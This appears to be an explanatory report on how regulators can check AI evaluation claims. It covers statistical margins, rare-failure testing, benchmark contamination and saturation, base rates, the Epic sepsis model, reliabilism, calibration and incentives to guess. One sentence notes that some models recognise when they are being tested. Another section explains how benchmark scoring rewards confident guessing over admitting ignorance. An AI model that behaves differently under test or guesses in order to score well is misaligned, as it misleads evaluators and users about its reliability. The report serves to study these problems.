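NIST has started to turn this kind of advice into guidance. Its January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), describes voluntary practices for choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. According to the Princeton researchers' comment on the draft, it says evaluators should account separately for variation between a model's answers and variation between test items, consider publishing the result for each item, and qualify their claims. It treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers wanted the draft to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement, because they had found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily.

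A companion document on statistics, NIST's AI 800-3, followed in February. It distinguishes two quantities that a single score can conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is harder to estimate because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. When NIST analysed 22 language models on three common benchmarks, it found that some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer whose model beat a rival on the test could therefore be wrong to conclude that it is the better model. Since Article 13 requires providers to state the accuracy that deployers can expect, they should normally report the generalised figure.

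NIST also shows how to get narrower intervals from the same data with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's capability. The model requires extra assumptions about the data, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. Disclosure matters for regulation because a provider could otherwise pick whichever assumptions bring its system over the threshold.

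This advice is standard in other sciences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a sample from a larger unseen population and gives formulas for analysing results, comparing two models and planning a test. Miller wrote that the literature on AI evaluations had "largely ignored" what other sciences know about analysing experiments. NIST still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in its January announcement.

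NIST also runs tests itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that keeps the test data from developers so that models cannot memorise the answers. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

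This guidance is voluntary, but a European supervisor could cite it as part of the "state of the art" that Article 8 requires providers to take into account, and ask why a company left out the margin of error.

### Failures too rare to test for

For some serious mistakes, a 90 per cent target is too low. Suppose the hospital wants to show that its system gives the lowest urgency level to fewer than one in 1,000 patients with heart attacks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, so the hospital can rule out a rate of p with 95 per cent confidence if it sees no failures in that many cases. Equivalently, after n cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

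| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 |

A hospital that treats 500 heart attacks a year would need six years of records for the second row and 6,000 years for the third. Both figures assume no failures. A single failure raises the number of cases needed for the second row from 3,000 to about 4,700, and even a system ten times safer than required would fail at least once in about a quarter of 3,000-case tests.

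Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule above, showing through testing alone that a system meets it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single machine.

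Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are found and fixed first. In the records of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the test record from before the fix does not fully apply to the repaired program. This is a real concern for AI, since retraining a model to remove one mistake may change its answers to other inputs.

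*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Google's cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

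The argument is sound as arithmetic. The replies to it look for evidence other than a long run of uneventful trials.

One option is to count a more common event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will protect people in driverless cars too. The test would then take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. This assumes that a driverless crash is no more likely to be fatal than an ordinary one. The test also needs a million miles without a crash, and Google's cars had been in 11 crashes, though seven were too minor to require a report to the authorities. The equivalent in the hospital would be to count every patient the system ranks too low. This would give far more data, but it would help only if those errors tend to have the same causes as the fatal ones.

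Developers can also test a performance claim in simulation. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, Kalra and Paddock's report suggested supplementing road tests with methods including simulators, accelerated testing, scenario tests and pilot studies. A developer can run three million simulated patients in a short time, and if the system never fails, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate in the simulator. That limit doesn't account for badly written notes that confuse the system if the simulator leaves them out. Simulation is most useful for finding failures, because a developer can check whether a simulated failure also happens in reality. A run without failures is weaker evidence, since the simulator's designers may not have thought to include the conditions that cause them.

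In a staged release, the hospital gathers evidence while using the system. After n cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, so another n cases should produce at most about three failures on average. The hospital could double the total number of patients at each stage and keep the plausible harm per stage roughly constant, provided it notices failures and stops when they occur. Patients bear the remaining risk, and three deaths may be too many, so staged release works best for failures that a nurse can catch in time.

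Prior evidence can also shorten the test. If a supervisor accepts that an earlier version's record is worth 2,000 clean cases, the test needs only 1,000 new ones to reach the required 3,000. But somebody has to justify the 2,000, and the justification weakens with every change to the model. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of dependability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to meet the highest requirements. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety software, recommends statistical testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

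For the triage system, a supervisor should therefore be suspicious of any declared failure rate far below 3 divided by the number of test cases. A hospital that tested the system on 2,000 heart-attack patients and declares a fatal error rate of one in a million either has other evidence, which it should be able to produce, or has no basis for the figure.

### What a regulator can recompute

How much an authority can check from the technical file depends on what the hospital includes about its 2,000-case test.

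| What the hospital provides | What the regulator can work out |
|---|---|
| The score of 92% | Nothing further |
| The number of cases | The simple interval, 90.8% to 93.2% |
| The result of each case, with a code for each patient | The interval corrected for repeat visits, 89.9% to 94.1% |
| Each patient's age, sex and diagnosis | The score and margin for each group |
| The system's suggestion and the doctors' answer | Other metrics, such as how often the system ranked urgent patients too low |
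| A dated test plan and the logs of all runs | Whether the threshold came before the results, and how many attempts the hospital made |
| The system itself, with its code and settings | Whether a new run gives similar results |

From the third row on, the regulator can disagree with the hospital without collecting new data. The hospital used the simple formula and passed its system, but the regulator, using the same 2,000 results, finds that the interval includes accuracies below 90 per cent. The hospital may answer that 0.5 overstates the correlation between visits. The regulator can check this too, because the file shows how often the system got a patient's notes all right or all wrong.

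The dated plan makes "prior defined" checkable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to write down and approve the experiments before work with the model begins. A hospital could prevent any later argument about dates by sending such a plan to the authority before the test.

Unreported attempts are harder to detect. The network advises evaluators to keep the settings they discarded and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, but if a contractor deletes nine bad runs, the file still looks complete. If the model runs on another company's servers, the regulator could compare the logs with that company's usage records, and may also need the company's help to repeat the test. Once the company retires the version the hospital tested, the regulator can still redo the calculations but can no longer run the system.

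## Checking that a test predicts performance in use

Suppose the hospital in Lyon tests more patients, and a regulator checks the calculation and agrees that the triage system sorts at least 90 per cent of them correctly. That result can be correct and still be a poor guide to how well the system will work next winter. The test may measure the wrong thing, the training data may have included the test answers, the hospital may use the system on different patients, or someone may have changed the system since the test. The score looks the same in all four cases, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell them apart.

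### The test measures something else

The hospital counts a suggestion as right if it matches the urgency level that three senior doctors agreed on. But the purpose of triage is to treat people before they come to harm. If the doctors underrate the urgency of heart attacks in older women, a system that makes the same mistake will score well, and those women will still wait too long. The test would then lack construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

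Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them further to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final set and assessed each benchmark.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
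|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The definitions are weaker than the first row suggests, because 47.8 per cent of them are contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two benchmarks could rank the same models differently even if neither contains an error.

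The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

The review may miss tests that companies publish without peer review. Most papers also had only one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the true figure is very unlikely to be so far above 16 per cent that the practice is common.

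To find this kind of fault, an outsider has to see what the test's designers meant to measure, a sample of the questions, the marking rules and the system's wrong answers. If a model fails maths questions mainly because it writes its answers in the wrong format, the test partly measures formatting. The outsider also needs a second measure that doesn't depend on the first, such as what happened to the patients at the hospital. If the system rated many people as low urgency who needed intensive care within a day, agreement with the doctors was the wrong thing to measure.

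The best-known measure of AI agents has a similar weakness. The evaluator METR publishes each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can mark, which makes them "cleaner" than most paid work. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of marking it automatically.

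*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from another index of AI capability rather than from METR's tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but their direction is consistent with METR's finding.

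### The answers were in the training data

A language model's training data may include published tests and their answers, which evaluators call contamination. The model can then score well on those tests without having the skill they are meant to measure. Models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped significantly when researchers replaced the questions with new ones of the same kind. Bean and colleagues regard this drop as a likely sign of contamination.

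The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its contractor trained the triage system on old intake notes, so the test is contaminated if those included any of the test notes. Training on other notes from the same patients could cause a milder version of the problem.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored 26 popular benchmarks on how well they guard against contamination and other faults. Their project, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone making a decision, and 196 remedies. The risk from each fault is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, which starts at 1, and benchmarks earn points for remedies that reduce either number. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this fault a severity of 0.8. Restricting access to the test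 cuts the likelihood to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24.

All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses, and most scored very low on longevity, which is how well a test stays informative over time. On a scale from 0 to 100, GSM8K scored 5 and Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder and newer test, scored 11. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI scored 9 in its public version and 52 in its private one. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that keeps its marking system secret, scored highest, at 75. It shares at least one author with the project that scored the benchmarks, so that result calls for some caution.

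McGregor and colleagues say the scores are low mainly because researchers have good reason to publish test data, which other scientists want so they can reproduce the results. Regulators face a dilemma because publishing a test lets anyone check whether its questions are sensible, but also lets developers train on them. Keeping the questions secret prevents such training, but outsiders then have to trust whoever wrote them. An independent body can hold the questions, as NIST does in its evaluation programme, but it has to keep writing new ones.

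BenchRisk's severities and likelihoods are expert estimates, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark separately agreed only moderately. Only seven benchmarks had enough data to compare longevity scores with how quickly models caught up with humans, which is too few to show that the scores predict that speed. The project also plans to accept benchmark authors' statements about their precautions without asking for evidence.

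An inspector who can see the training data can search it for the test questions. At the hospital, this takes only a list of patient codes and dates for both sets of notes. For a general-purpose model, the AI Act requires the developer to publish only a summary of the training content, so most outsiders need questions written after the model's training ended. If the model does worse on these, and they are no harder than the old ones, contamination is a likely explanation. Outsiders can compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to people, or to a model whose training ended before either set existed.

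### Why tests of the most capable models wear out

A secret test also stops being useful once the best systems pass nearly all of it, because the score then shows only the minimum a system can do. METR's tests of AI agents reached this point within months of being enlarged. In January, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In early March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

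Replacing such a test takes a lot of expert time because METR defines a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. If two experts each attempted 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, they would need 3,200 hours in total. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30 minutes. Improving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

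METR published new results in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these may remain useful as tests for longer, but marking them is slower and experts can disagree about the marks.

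A worn-out test is a particular problem for company safety frameworks, because it can no longer show that a model is safely below a threshold beyond the test's hardest tasks. To notice this, an outsider needs the results for each task, especially the hardest, and a record of which human completion times the evaluator measured and which it estimated. As Rost noted, some models can also recognise tests, which makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence of their behaviour in use.

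### The users or the setting differ

Even a fresh, well-designed test measures performance only on the kinds of cases it contains. Suppose the housing benefit agency buys software that detects fraudulent claims. The software flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of honest claims unflagged (its specificity). The developer tested it on claims that investigators already found suspicious, 20 per cent of which were fraudulent. Only 2 per cent of all the claims the agency receives are fraudulent.

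| Per 1,000 claims | In the test, 20% fraudulent | In use, 2% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Honest claims | 800 | 980 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |

The software is 90 per cent accurate in both settings, but a clerk who relies on the developer's test would expect about two in three flagged claimants to be committing fraud. In fact, about five in six are honest. The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, where the base rate is the share of cases that are positive, is:

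(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If the developer publishes the sensitivity and specificity, the agency can enter its own fraud rate and see the problem before it accuses anyone. An accuracy figure alone isn't enough to do this. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new setting, and the history of one medical product shows that assuming this is risky.

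#### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that supplies hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on patients outside Epic's own data. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that it performed worse than earlier reports had suggested. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not only 63 times out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. It caught a third of the cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were right. In other external tests, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher between 47 and 83 times out of 100, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical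 Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have been detecting their suspicions.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed this and other problems and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

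| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Pairs of patients ranked correctly | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. Epic's own tests had given ranking figures of 83 to 86 per cent, which this time were reasonable as an overall description but still a poor guide to performance at any particular hospital. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

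Different base rates don't explain these results, because Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's share of sepsis patients, which by itself should have made its alerts more reliable. The model gave false alarms on 17 per cent of Michigan's visits without sepsis, compared with 4 per cent of MetroHealth's. If Michigan had had MetroHealth's false-alarm rate, almost 40 per cent of its alerts would have been right instead of 13 per cent. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital, and that it does worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients.

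The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the score in that situation. At Michigan, this removed 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so catching 60 per cent of the remaining cases means catching only about 42 per cent of the total.

With so many visits, the confidence interval for each site's ranking figure extends only about one percentage point either way, yet the sites differ by up to ten points. A large test at one hospital can therefore give a precise figure that is wrong for another. An outsider needs results from the place where people will use the system or, failing that, separate results from several similar places. Each set of results should include the base rate, alert threshold and number of excluded cases. The four-site study can't show whether the alerts save lives, because it was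 not designed to measure that.

### The system has changed since the test

Epic's two models share a name, but the first is a fairly simple statistical formula and the second combines many decision trees. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 health care organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. A hospital using the first version will expect too much if it assumes the 2026 results apply to its own system. Hospitals using the second version may also have different systems, because each can tune its own copy. All four health systems in the study had tuned theirs, so the results don't cover the untuned model.

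The four systems introduced the second version in a way that others could copy. The second version triggered the alerts while the first continued to score the same patients silently, so researchers could compare the two without worrying that one had easier cases.

An unchanged overall score doesn't prove that an update was harmless. Suppose the triage contractor replaces version 3.1 with version 3.2, and both get 460 of the same 500 notes right. The update may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 25 new ones, which only the results for each note would reveal. Nurses who had learned where to distrust the old version would then be watching for the corrected errors instead of the new ones.

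A system can also change how people work. Doctors who receive a sepsis alert may order antibiotics and laboratory cultures sooner, and the four-site study used those orders to decide who had sepsis. An alert could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second version was introduced, which is some reassurance, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

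To tell whether an old score still applies, an outsider needs the exact version that was tested, the dates and contents of later changes, and a fixed set of cases to run on both the old and new versions. The developer shouldn't see those cases, or it could tune each update to them. A fixed set can't show that the patients or the staff have changed, so someone has to keep collecting new cases while the system is in use.

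## Judging whether a system's answers can be believed

A sound test measures how often a system is right, such as 70 times in 100, but the person using the system has to decide whether to believe a single answer. Suppose the housing benefit agency gives its clerks a language model that answers questions about the rules. A clerk asks whether a claimant with a foreign pension qualifies, and the model answers that she doesn't. Neither the clerk nor the engineers can trace how the model reached that answer, so the clerk needs some other reason to believe it.

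### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know them all. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a simulation performs too many calculations too quickly for any person or group to follow. Large language models have the same problem, and disclosure does not solve it. A court can make a company reveal a secret scoring formula, but if the developer published a model's billions of weights, the clerk would know no more about her answer.

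Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can justifiably believe a result without checking every step. Otherwise, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts process reliabilism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes as explaining justification by how well a process leads to true beliefs. They use an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck, but one from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, and the drinker can expect that without knowing how the machine works.

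In Goldman's version, a belief is justified if the process really is reliable, even if nobody has any evidence of that. This is little use to a supervisor, who needs the evidence. Durán and Formanek therefore also expect people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation:** checking that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics, and comparing its results with measurements.
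- **Robustness analysis:** building several different models and seeing whether they agree. Their example compares two simulations of a flu-like epidemic, one of which represents individual Italians.
- **Past implementations:** looking at which methods have worked before and which have failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** relying on the judgement of specialists, which they consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

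Each source needs its own support. For example, a comparison with measurements is only as good as the measurements. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

### Which answers count towards the record

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) states the reliabilist position in a form that testers can use. According to the paper, someone who believes a model's outputs will form true beliefs as often as the model is accurate "over the relevant set of situations". The hard part is deciding which situations are relevant.

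Suppose the agency tests its assistant on 1,000 questions and it gets 698 right. Of these questions, 300 concern rules that changed this year, and it gets only 165 of them right. The clerk's question about foreign pensions also concerns a rule that changed this year. The assistant's accuracy is about 70 per cent across all the test questions and 55 per cent on those about changed rules. On questions about changed pension rules, it might be 30 per cent, or there might be too few questions to tell. All these figures can be correct, but if the clerk keeps narrowing the class, it will eventually contain only her own question, for which there is no test record.

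One reply is to count only similar cases and similar answers, while keeping the group large enough to measure. This seems right, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and a provider could choose groups that make its product look good. A regulator can limit this by requiring the provider to name the question types before the test and report the results for each type separately.

Durán (2025) accepts in *Beyond transparency* that a system may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' judgement. The American record was therefore a poor reason for a Danish doctor to believe Watson's recommendations, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that Watson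 was wrong.

Durán also argues that accuracy alone cannot justify belief. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a model on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people. Given one photo of each, it would have scored the criminal's face higher about 95 times out of 100. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán still thinks nobody should believe its classifications, because the model had no connection to what is known about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions. He argues that reliability should rest on scientific knowledge and open debate as well as technical performance.

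A strict reliabilist could reach the same verdict more simply by saying that Wu and Zhang tested the wrong set of faces. Durán suspects this too, and doubts that the accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of photos. But the additional requirements are useful in practice because they give an outsider reason to be suspicious before anyone has collected that larger set.

### Rare disasters and different users

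Humphreys later objected that a high success rate is not always enough to justify trust. If a face recognition system that is nearly always right places one innocent person at a crime scene, people may reasonably stop trusting it, even though its success rate has hardly changed. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* replies that it matters whether the error was random. If independent runs under similar conditions produce the same serious error, it is almost certainly systematic, and investigators should look for the check that was missing or unsuitable. In one case, the NarxCare system flagged a patient as a drug abuser because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, and nobody had checked whether it could tell them apart.

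This reply explains how to regain trust after someone notices an error, but it offers less protection against the first error. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight because of software that had worked properly on Ariane 4. For a clerk or a passenger, it seems better to base the required success rate on how much harm an error would do.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, defend this view and add that the reliability that matters is that of the person and the system together. They describe a rescue robot that displays "door, 100%". A novice may accept this without question, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can belong to a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. They also argue that most users cannot judge this themselves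 and need certifiers, who in turn need a list of the main design choices and known problems. Some knowledge of the system's internals is therefore still necessary. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, makes the related objection that features inside a system are indispensable to its reliability.

Knowing how reliable a system is also leaves some decisions undecided. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers doctors who disagree with a diagnostic system. It concludes that deferring to whichever is more reliable does not yet resolve such disagreements. At the agency, a clerk might be more reliable than the assistant on average but less reliable on pensions. Smart, James and colleagues argue that where using a model needs a moral justification, reliability is not enough, and the organisation must also build robust human processes around the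 model's outputs. An accurate prediction that a tenant will fall behind on rent doesn't settle whether anyone may evict her because of it.

It is therefore important that users can tell good answers from bad ones as they arrive. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on philosophical work about human informants, who need to be competent and to give a detectable sign of when to rely on them. The obvious sign for a machine is a confidence figure.

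### Checking stated confidence

Suppose the assistant attaches a confidence of either 90 or 60 per cent to each of its 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 400 | 248 | 62% | 2 points |

The usual summary is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

(600 × 15 + 400 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 9.8 percentage points

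This figure, called the expected calibration error, is zero when every stated confidence matches the share of right answers. The margin of error, from the confidence interval formula given earlier, is about 3.5 points for the first row and 4.8 for the second. The assistant is therefore clearly overconfident when it says 90 per cent, but the 2-point gap in the second row could be chance. Because the expected calibration error counts every gap as positive, chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out, so a small test can make even a perfectly calibrated system look slightly miscalibrated.

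A low calibration error doesn't make a system useful. If the assistant gave every answer a confidence of 70 per cent, its error would be only 0.2 points, but the clerk couldn't tell which answers to check. She also needs the answers with higher confidence to be right more often than the others.

An average can also hide errors that differ by type of question. Engineers could relabel every "90%" as "75%", which would cut the error from 9.8 to 0.8 points. But suppose those 600 answers consist of all 300 about new rules, 55 per cent of which are right, and 300 about old rules, 95 per cent of which are right. The new label is then 20 points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second. A regulator should therefore ask for calibration by question type as well as accuracy.

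Some questions, such as which of two job offers someone should take, have no known right answer to check a system's answer against. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a certificate based on four tiers of behavioural tests. The certificate distinguishes a recommendation supported throughout the situation described from one supported only once the user fills in certain details. These tests can show a user that a recommendation is fragile, but a stable recommendation could still be bad advice, because a model may be wrong in the same way every time.

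### Why models guess

When an assistant lacks the information to answer a question, the best answer is usually "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers to both stages of a model's training. The model first learns to imitate a large collection of text, and some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they calculate that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Further training could then teach the model to admit ignorance.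 But developers want high scores on popular benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

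p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is above 75 per cent, so a model that wants a high score should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. In general, a threshold of t needs a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t), which is 1 point at 50 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75 per cent, but its own formula gives 3.)

The two scoring rules favour opposite behaviour from the agency's assistant:

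| Scoring rule | Answers all 1,000 questions | Declines the 400 it is 60% sure of |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 698 | 450 |
| 3 points off for each wrong answer | −208 | 0 |

The second column also shows how much overconfidence lowered the assistant's score. If the remaining 600 answers had been right 90 per cent of the time, as the assistant stated, it would have scored 360 instead of 0.

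An auditor can use this method even on a system that never states its confidence. The auditor sets several penalties for wrong answers and checks whether the system declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues note that letting a model search for information does not remove the incentive to guess, since the model can still gain by guessing when the search finds nothing. They show that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of current models' hallucination this causes.

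### How current models perform

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. It separates accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, from the hallucination rate, which is how often the model guesses wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, different models lead on the two measures. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 per cent. Judging by its name, it is a tiny model, and its rate is probably low because it often declines to answer.

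The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but the percentage leaves out the questions it got right, so it is not the share of all questions that the model hallucinated on.

| | Cautious model | Knowledgeable model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Declined | 48 | 10 |
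| Hallucination rate | 2 of 50, or 4% | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 2 of 52, or 4% | 10 of 90, or 11% |
| Score, losing 1 point per error | 48 | 70 |
| Score, losing 9 points per error | 32 | −10 |

The knowledgeable model scores higher than the cautious one if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, which is how Artificial Analysis calculates its net score. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right answer gains, the cautious model scores higher. This illustrates Schmidt and Blatt's point about stakes, because a benchmark's ranking depends on the penalty its designers chose for errors. An agency that decides whether people can pay their rent may need a higher penalty.

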